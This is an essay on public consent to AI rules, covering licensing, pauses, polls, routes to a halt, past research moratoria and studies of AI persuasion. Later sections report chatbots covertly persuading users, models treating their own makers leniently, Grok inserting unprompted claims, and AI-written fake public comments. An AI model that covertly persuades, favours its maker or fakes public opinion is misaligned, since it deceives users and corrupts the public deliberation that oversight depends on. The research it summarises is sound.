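Critics of licensing argue that it protects the large companies it is supposed to control from competition. A company like OpenAI can afford lawyers and months of testing, while a start-up may not be able to. Large companies also tend to know the officials and help to write the standards, so the tests may suit their models. People who believe this may see a favour to a big company every time a small one is refused a licence, and even carefully run hearings could look to them like a cover for favouritism.

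Rules can make a market more concentrated even when nobody intends it. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted longer in advertising.

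Supporters can reply that a law can exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape by setting up a small subsidiary. The year of lobbying against the act also suggests that the biggest developers didn't see the original version as protection. They may have supported the final version because they couldn't stop it, or because they liked having similar, fairly mild rules in two large states.

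This reply works well for New York's law, because filing a form and paying a fee will keep few companies out of the market. It is weaker for a true licence, which would let officials decide who may compete. Exempting companies with low revenue would also leave a dangerous gap. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a very capable model while earning far less than $500 million a year.

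A licence could instead depend on what a model can do, regardless of who makes it, and the agency could pay for testing when an applicant can't afford it. Delays would still hurt small companies most. The agency could publish its refusal rates and waiting times by company size, so that critics could check whether small applicants were refused more often or waited longer.

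## Pauses and bans

An agency that refuses a licence can cite the test that the model failed. A pause also stops models that nobody has built yet, so officials have no test results for them. It stops careful developers along with careless ones, which is hard to justify to a chief executive whose last model passed every test.

A pause is easier to defend in one respect, because officials don't choose between applicants and so have fewer chances to favour anyone. But they must still choose a starting date, and any date will suit some companies better than others. A company that finished training its best model the week before would keep its lead until the pause ended, while a rival with a week of training left would have to stop.

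The drawbacks of a pause also begin immediately. Software owners have to wait for the next model, and so do patients whose diseases it might help researchers understand. If the pause prevents a disaster, it looks the same to the public as a pause that nobody needed. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied a similar problem in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

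A government that thinks the danger is close may also have no time for the long consultation that people tolerated for an airline rule. A national pause doesn't bind developers abroad, so its opponents can say it only changes who builds the dangerous model, and a fair hearing doesn't resolve that objection.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people in late September found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought the pace was too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

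Other pollsters get similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly" in February. Another 16 per cent were not sure, so the majority doesn't come from making undecided people pick a side. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that about six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly.

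Fewer pollsters have asked about stopping AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must therefore have supported both, even though a company can't do both at once. Many people probably answered both questions as if they had been asked whether they wanted more caution.

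A conditional halt is much more popular than a permanent one. In a polling memo by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants a halt, 40 per cent of respondents thought developers should halt "expert-level AI" until they prove it controllable and safe, and 17 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it.

### Why wanting a slower pace isn't consent to a halt

Someone who says AI is moving too fast hasn't said what should be done about it. They may want more testing, or want only the most reckless company to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes a September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

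The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between two policies at a time. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
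| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Advocates of a pause could quote the first row as a mandate, and opponents could quote the second as a rejection. The institute reasonably reads the 63 per cent as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. But the comparison with standards was a little unfair to the ban, because the standards in the question included guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control. Voters who doubt that anyone can yet build such guardrails had no way to say so.

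Questions that mention China also give different results depending on whether they say that slowing down could mean falling behind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not mention that caution might mean losing. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll that did raise this possibility. In that poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

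In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Companies can follow stricter rules and keep working, so this doesn't necessarily show more support for a pause than Politico found. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead. Many people may not think there is a lead to lose. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), more Americans said China was ahead in AI than said the United States was. The gap was widest among women, 41 per cent of whom said China was ahead and 7 per cent the United States.

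In these questions, pollsters did not mention any personal harm from a halt, such as a lost job or a delayed treatment, or ask people who oppose a halt whether companies should still obey it. Trust in the likely decision-makers is low. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and in the Fox News poll, 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

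### Who could order a halt

In the autumn of 2026, Americans tried or proposed four ways of slowing or stopping advanced AI. These differ in who decides and who can speak before the decision is made.

| Route | Who decides | Who is heard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Congress and the president | Voters at elections, witnesses, lobbyists | Sanders and Casar's bill has not become law |
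| Lawsuit | A California judge, then appeal courts | Four non-profits and the companies they sued | Filed on 12 November; no ruling reported |
| Company decision | Anthropic's leaders | Anyone they choose to ask | Training delayed from November until at least January |
| International agreement | National governments | Mainly other governments | No agreement to pause |

Legislation has the best claim to public authority because voters can remove legislators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, in addition to its temporary pause. Sanders and Casar announced the bill before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the public couldn't yet examine what it would prohibit.

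The definition of superintelligence will matter a great deal. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. People could reasonably disagree about whether some existing models already qualify. A company that broke the ban would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", so its executives would have good reason to ask exactly what the ban covers. Independent experts would advise the new agency, but the summary doesn't mention a role for ordinary citizens.

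The bill's prospects depend on the next Congress. The current one ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to introduce the bill again. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and could veto a pause.

Advocacy groups can seek a pause in court without majority support. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. The complaint's list of such practices includes developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. No defendant had responded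 a day after the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

A court has several of the qualities that make a procedure seem fair. The judge has no stake in the result, both sides can test the evidence, and the loser gets written reasons and can appeal. But the software owner isn't a party and could at most ask permission to submit a brief. He might also wonder why one judge in San Francisco should decide the future of a national industry. The judge may never consider how dangerous AI is, because private groups can generally use this law only if the practice has cost them money or property.

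Anthropic's delay raises fewer objections because a company is entitled to postpone its own product. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

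The delay had already begun when the public heard about it, so outsiders had no say in it. They also can't tell whether Anthropic would have needed some of those weeks anyway, and the company can resume whenever it likes. These problems don't matter much if people treat the delay as one company's choice, but they matter more if politicians cite it as a reason not to legislate, because the teacher would then depend on a decision she can't influence.

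In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would instead slow development, with outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He may be right that a slower pace is easier to sustain than a pause. But his company would gain if the law slowed its rivals too, so officials would need to hear from people with no such interest.

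Only an international agreement could deal with rivals abroad. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 per cent of voters supported international coordination and 26 per cent opposed it. Amodei welcomes the much smaller step the United States and China have taken so far, an incident-reporting hotline that requires neither country to stop anything. Governments would negotiate a pause largely in private, and the German experiment on trade talks suggests that secrecy could somewhat reduce public support for the result. People in countries with no AI industry might have the least influence over the agreement, although a catastrophe could reach them too.

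### Emergency rules during the pandemic

Governments imposed COVID-19 restrictions within days and consulted almost nobody, so the pandemic offers some evidence on how people respond to hurried rules. In *What predicts adherence to COVID-19 government guidelines?* (2020), Liam Wright, Andrew Steptoe and Daisy Fancourt followed about 51,000 British adults through the first three months of lockdown. They repeatedly asked participants about their compliance and their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic. Participants reported complying more when their own confidence rose.

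The researchers compared each person with the same person in other weeks, so a lasting trait such as respect for authority can't explain the result, though something that changed from week to week could. People also reported their own behaviour. Finally, confidence that a government can handle a crisis is different from a belief that it has the right to give orders.

Kristina Murphy and colleagues surveyed 1,595 Australians for *Why people comply with COVID-19 social distancing restrictions* (2020) and found that a sense of duty to support the authorities was more closely related to compliance than fear of the virus or of punishment was. A single survey can't show that duty caused the compliance, but this one suggests that people can feel bound by a rule they had no part in making.

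That goodwill can disappear quickly. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during lockdown. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) found that confidence in the government then fell sharply in England, with no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. A government that paused commercial AI but exempted its military's projects might provoke the same anger, even if it had good reasons for the exemption.

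An AI pause would probably start with less public goodwill than the 2020 lockdowns did, because people could see hospitals filling up then, while a pause would have to rest on predictions and test results. But most people would give up much less under a pause, since they could keep using the models they already had.

### A research halt that lasted three years

The closest precedent for pausing AI research comes from virology. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such *gain-of-function* research, which gives a virus new abilities, thought it could help predict pandemics, but critics thought it could start one.

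In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax and bird flu. On 17 October the White House announced that it would stop new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. The White House announced a consultation on the same day, but it imposed the pause before the consultation took place.

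The consultation was thorough. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016. A consulting firm estimated the risks and benefits, and an ethicist wrote a separate analysis. A board of outside advisers published its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky experiments before funding them, and the pause ended after more than three years.

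Officials also narrowed the pause while it was in effect. It initially stopped 21 projects, but they later let about ten continue, including work on MERS that researchers considered important for public health. Scientists who lost funding had a real chance to show that the pause should not have covered their work. This was more useful than a general invitation to comment, and an AI agency could offer a similar chance to companies whose models posed little danger.

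The procedure had weaknesses too. Most participants were specialists, and the National Institutes of Health both funded the research and helped run the consultation, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. The pause applied only to federal money, so privately funded laboratories and foreign ones that didn't need American grants could carry on.

In 2019 *Science* revealed that reviewers had approved two bird-flu projects under the new system without a public announcement. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby protested that the public didn't know who the reviewers were or why they had said yes. The long consultation that produced the policy hadn't settled the dispute over this research. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, President Trump suspended dangerous gain-of-function research again.

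### End dates, reviews and late consultation

A government that had no time to consult can still say when a pause will end. It could name a date, an event or a standard of proof.

A **date** is the easiest to check, but people notice when officials break it. In March 2020, while Italians expected their lockdown to end on 3 April, Guglielmo Briscese and colleagues asked 894 of them how they would react to an extension. *Compliance with COVID-19 Social-Distancing Measures in Italy* (2020) reported that people were less willing to keep isolating if the extension was longer than they had expected, and more willing if it was shorter. So an optimistic date could do more harm than a cautious one. Anthropic avoided this problem by promising a delay of at least six weeks, though outsiders can't be sure when it will end.

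Ending a pause when a specified **event** occurs ties the pause to its purpose, but the event may never come. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress couldn't agree on such a law, the halt would become permanent. Sanders and Casar's later bill uses a more definite event, when the new regulator is ready to work. Companies would then have a reason to want the regulator running soon, but also to press for hasty, weak rules.

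Proof of safety, which many people say they want, may be the hardest condition to meet for lifting a pause. Someone has to decide what counts as proof, and a person who fears AI can always ask for one more test. Unless the law names the tests and an impartial body to judge them, the software owner could fairly say that the pause is effectively a ban.

A review date forces the government to defend a pause again once it knows more, but only if the review covers the powers used to impose the pause. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its emergency provisions. In September 2020, after a debate of about 90 minutes, members voted 330 to 24 to keep them. But ministers had imposed most lockdown rules under an older public health law, so a vote to end the provisions would have left those rules in force.

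The review should also ask the public again, because opinion can change a great deal while a rule is in force. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that questioned mostly the same people twice, opposition to new data centres near their homes rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, while the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. A government that paused AI with public support couldn't assume that the same people would still support the pause a year later, once they had seen its drawbacks.

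Consulting people after a pause has started can still change the exemptions, the conditions for ending the pause and the rules that follow, but it can't give a company back the months it has lost or bind a foreign rival. The students who spoke too late to change their target still valued being heard, and people consulted during a pause would have more influence than those students had. Nobody appears to have tested whether an end date, a review or a late hearing makes opponents more willing to accept a halt to AI, and research on people who don't get the outcome they wanted suggests that any gain would be small.

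## How AI persuasion can change opinions about AI rules

Most polls measure what people think about AI rules before anyone has argued with them about a particular rule. Once a government proposes a licence or a pause, companies and campaigners will try to change people's minds, and AI systems are now very good at that. The companies with the most popular chatbots would have to obey the rules and have billions of dollars at stake. They could try to influence the debate through chatbots that people consult about recipes and tax returns.

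Changing minds is a normal part of politics. If a chatbot gives a teacher accurate reasons to think that an AI licensing law would fail, and she turns against it, nobody has wronged her. Whether AI persuasion threatens public consent to AI rules depends on how strong it is, why it works and what people know about it at the time.

### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to argue for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up almost 12 points closer to its position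 than a control group.

Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Facts, or what looked like facts, mattered more. Models were 27 per cent more persuasive when told to present facts and evidence than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

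GPT-4o made more claims when told to use facts, but only 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest campaign could therefore be about as effective as a dishonest one, but a campaigner who tunes a model only to persuade may spread falsehoods without intending to.

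Other researchers have found exceptions to parts of this account. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same fact-heavy instructions did not increase persuasiveness overall and made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, whereas Argyle (2025) found that conversation and targeting added little to the effect of a single generic message.

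AI can be more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, conversations with AI models raised support for letting unauthorised immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against three groups of expert persuaders: 56 elite debaters, including four world champions; professional canvassers from a fundraising firm; and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

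| Persuader | Average movement towards the persuader's side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The coached debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. AI replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second. When the researchers made AI write replies of human length at human speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of material AI can deliver, and it might be smaller in a spoken debate, where AI would have to deliver its words more slowly.

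People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, so an AI company or a regulator can't rely on its audience to catch its mistakes.

### From opinions to signatures

Changed opinions affect a rule only if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two studies, the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation than after a non-political one.

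Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased petition signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

A company could therefore collect many signatures against an AI licence without making the licence any less popular. The signatures would be real, unlike comments sent to officials in citizens' names without the citizens' consent. But an official would be wrong to conclude from a long petition that the public had changed its mind.

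### What happens in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid the participants, who didn't choose the subject. An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), argued that an estimate of the danger should account for whether people receive a message at all, as well as whether they accept it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot. The 3,160 participants, registered voters in three US states, first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. Others used an ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

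The covert version moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, a change indistinguishable from zero. On a fuller set of three questions, the effect was barely detectable. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot seldom attempted it. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also short, at about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded than others.

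The comparison between 1 and 21 points slightly overstates the relative effect of open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured it within minutes, whereas some of the covert mentions were weeks old when their effect was measured. The effects of persuasion fade with time, and in the *Levers* experiments between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the contest with expert persuaders, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

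A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose opponents of an AI licence got one voter in 20 to have an open conversation with a chatbot, and support among those voters fell by 21 points. Support in the whole electorate would fall by about 1 point:

21 × 0.05 = 1.05

If only 15 per cent of the effect lasted until a vote the following year, about 0.16 points would remain. That could decide a very close vote, but it's far too small to manufacture public opinion.

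The experiments also leave out the other side's reply. In a real campaign, the teacher would also hear from supporters of the licence, who might offset all or only part of the opponents' influence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had no effect. Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI, so if the finding holds on this subject, rival AI campaigns could help opponents of the rules more than supporters.

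How much AI can change opinions also depends heavily on how settled they are. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. Opinions about AI licences are probably unsettled for now, like those about basic income, but a long campaign could make them firmer.

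None of this rules out more determined covert persuasion, since Velez and colleagues didn't train their models to be more persuasive and told the chatbot to be restrained. Even so, users rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers and being embarrassed, as xAI was in May 2025 when its chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

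### When persuasion undermines consent

Suppose the teacher turns against the licence law after talking to a chatbot. If she would drop her new opinion after learning how the chatbot persuaded her, that opinion is a poor guide to what she consents to. She would have most reason to drop it if someone had hidden the chatbot's purpose, given her false information, used tools that the law's supporters couldn't get, or kept her from hearing their case. The same standard has to apply if a regulator's chatbot persuades her to support the law.

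There is good evidence that AI persuasion works better when people don't consider that the AI may have a hidden purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans and warned some of them that anyone can instruct an AI model to persuade and that it may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half. A warning might also make people discount true arguments, which would make honest persuaders less effective.

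Labelling a message as AI-written may not, on its own, protect people from being persuaded by it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI, perhaps because they assumed a machine had no stake in the matter. An AI company does have a stake in AI rules, so a useful label would name the sponsor and its purpose.

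Governments have broken this standard as well. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda for a clean-water rule. Hundreds of people posted a message on social media supporting the agency's work, and readers couldn't tell that the agency had written it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power does nothing to justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. An AI agency that secretly used chatbots to build support for its licences would have this problem even if the licences were a good idea.

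Both sides have a reason not to say when they are trying to persuade people, because saying so can make people think less of them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People found it less acceptable when its aim was to persuade them rather than inform them, and less acceptable from a chatbot than from a human. They also thought worse of the organisation responsible. A regulator could persuade people this way and still lose some of the trust it needs for its next decision.

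Accuracy is easier to judge by the same standard for both sides, because good intentions don't make a claim any truer. A company that says licences will end cancer research needs evidence, and so does a campaigner who says the next model will probably kill everyone. Audiences are bad at spotting errors, so someone else has to check. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and watch for a sudden change in the answers.

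Equal access depends on both tools and audience. The tools are getting cheap. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI. A parents' group might be able to do the same, but it couldn't reach the hundreds of millions of people who use commercial chatbots each week. Companies have used their products in politics before. In 2020, Uber used its app to urge Californians to vote for Proposition 22, which let ride-hailing companies avoid treating drivers as employees.

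AI companies can also decide what their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the paper on expert persuaders that this would give the companies influence even if every campaign could buy the same model. So far the companies seem permissive, and every chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first study argued the side it was given. But those conversations were about immigration and the minimum wage, not rules for AI companies.

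Unequal reach alone can't invalidate consent, because if it did, hardly any election would be legitimate. It does more damage when combined with secrecy, because supporters of a rule can't answer arguments they don't know people are hearing.

The chatbot people use may affect how much they hear of opposing views. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* test of chatbots' answers to controversial political questions, in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and Anthropic's Claude in 57 per cent.

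### Chatbots on their makers and on AI rules

If chatbots favoured the companies that made them, they could affect opinions about AI rules without anyone running a campaign. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested for this by giving 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models were asked 25 kinds of question, including whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

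Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more leniently. On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 is the greatest possible favouritism, scores ranged from 0.15 for xAI to 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no clear bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

One of the most slanted answers came from a DeepSeek model and concerned a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly taking its data. The model wrote that this was not a reason to regulate DeepSeek more and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic."

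A person who asked about one story probably wouldn't notice a bias this small, and a company may not have intended it. Some of Claude's answers warned users that Anthropic had made the model and that they should be sceptical. This kind of disclosure is easy to add, but no other tested model offered it. Finke and Casper didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. A bias about scandals also may not extend to rules, since a company may favour a rule that burdens its rivals.

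*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured whether 4,088 Americans changed their minds after discussing policy proposals with six chatbots, which had no instructions to persuade. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they may give offensive answers or use a person's past conversations. About 44 per cent of the people who discussed these 34 proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

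Hewitt and colleagues judged whether this influence was acceptable by comparing it with *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of people study balanced material, question competing experts and discuss the issue in small groups. On average, the chatbots moved opinion in much the same direction as the polls had. That is mildly reassuring, since chatbots that served their makers' interests would probably have moved it in a different direction. However, Meta had helped to organise the deliberative poll on chatbots. People who deliberated together also ended up with more similar views, unlike those who talked to a chatbot.

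These proposals were about product design. The published results don't show how much AI can change opinions on licences, mandatory evaluations or pauses, so estimates for those rules have to come from research on other topics.

### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors have also set up conventional political groups to influence AI rules. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, which wants a single national standard instead of differing state laws. The group said it raised $125 million that year. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections.

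On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use. Leading the Future had to report its donors, but a voter who saw the advertisements could turn against Bores over immigration without learning that their sponsors cared about AI. Her vote would then be no evidence of what she thought of the RAISE Act. Public First Action doesn't have to name all its donors, although Anthropic announced its own gift. Supporters of AI safeguards who object to undisclosed donations should also object to those made to Public First Action.

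Large budgets don't prove that anyone changed their mind, and studies of campaign advertising usually find small effects on how people see a candidate. But the spending can affect which laws pass without persuading voters, for example when a legislator drops an AI bill because she fears such advertisements.

### Opposing a rule and distrusting the process

Persuading people that a rule is bad can reduce their support for the agency that enforces it, but persuading them that the process behind the rule was rigged can reduce the agency's perceived legitimacy. If a chatbot convinces a software owner that the licence threshold is too low, he can campaign for a higher one and still accept the agency's refusals in the meantime. If it convinces him that the officials take orders from a rival firm, he has little reason to accept anything they decide.

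Sometimes the accusation is true, and people ought to hear it. A campaigner who tells the teacher that AI companies lobbied for a year while New York weakened its law gives her accurate information about whose views counted. If he adds, without evidence, that the companies bribed the governor, he is asking her to reject the law for a reason he can't support. Officials can also make unsupported accusations, defending the law by dismissing every critic as a front for the industry.

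The experiments above measured opinions about policies and candidates, or actions such as signing and donating, so nobody knows how well AI would spread a false story about a rigged process. Some people would probably believe such a story, because people who dislike a decision already tend to think the procedure was unfair, and redacted evidence leaves gaps that an accusation can fill. The petition experiments also suggest that AI is especially good at getting people to act on what they already believe.

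An agency would struggle to rebut such stories one at a time if a chatbot can make 37 claims in a single conversation. It would do better to publish its meetings, test methods and reasons before anyone makes an accusation, so that journalists and opponents can check them. It should also avoid using covert persuasion, because anyone who discovered it would have real evidence that the process was rigged.

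## AI-written comments and false signs of public opinion

A campaign can convince officials that the public agrees with it without persuading the public. It only needs messages that seem to come from citizens, and AI can write any number of them, each worded differently.

Suppose the AI agency proposes a testing standard and receives 20,000 emails against it, most of them fake. Officials may weaken the standard because they think the public hates it. They may also miss an email from the owner of a software company explaining a real problem for small firms. Once a journalist uncovers the campaign, both sides have an excuse to reject the result. If the agency weakened the standard, its supporters can say that somebody bought the decision. If the agency kept it, opponents who wrote their own emails can say that officials treated them as fakes.

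Irish officials have already struggled to find the point in AI-written submissions. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office, which hears appeals about access to environmental information, now accepts them only through its website or by post. One official wrote that some appeals were so long that "you are at risk of missing something". An appeal there costs €50, while commenting on an American rule is free.

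The loss of trust is harder to demonstrate. None of the experiments described so far measured whether news of fake comments makes people less willing to accept a decision. But such comments would give people who dislike a decision a good reason to call the procedure unfair.

### The gas heater rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps, partly by charging manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance. The agency had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although most items before it attract fewer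 than ten comments.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, later took credit for the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. CiviClick said it had contacted over half a million people.

Agency staff noticed that several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and that another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

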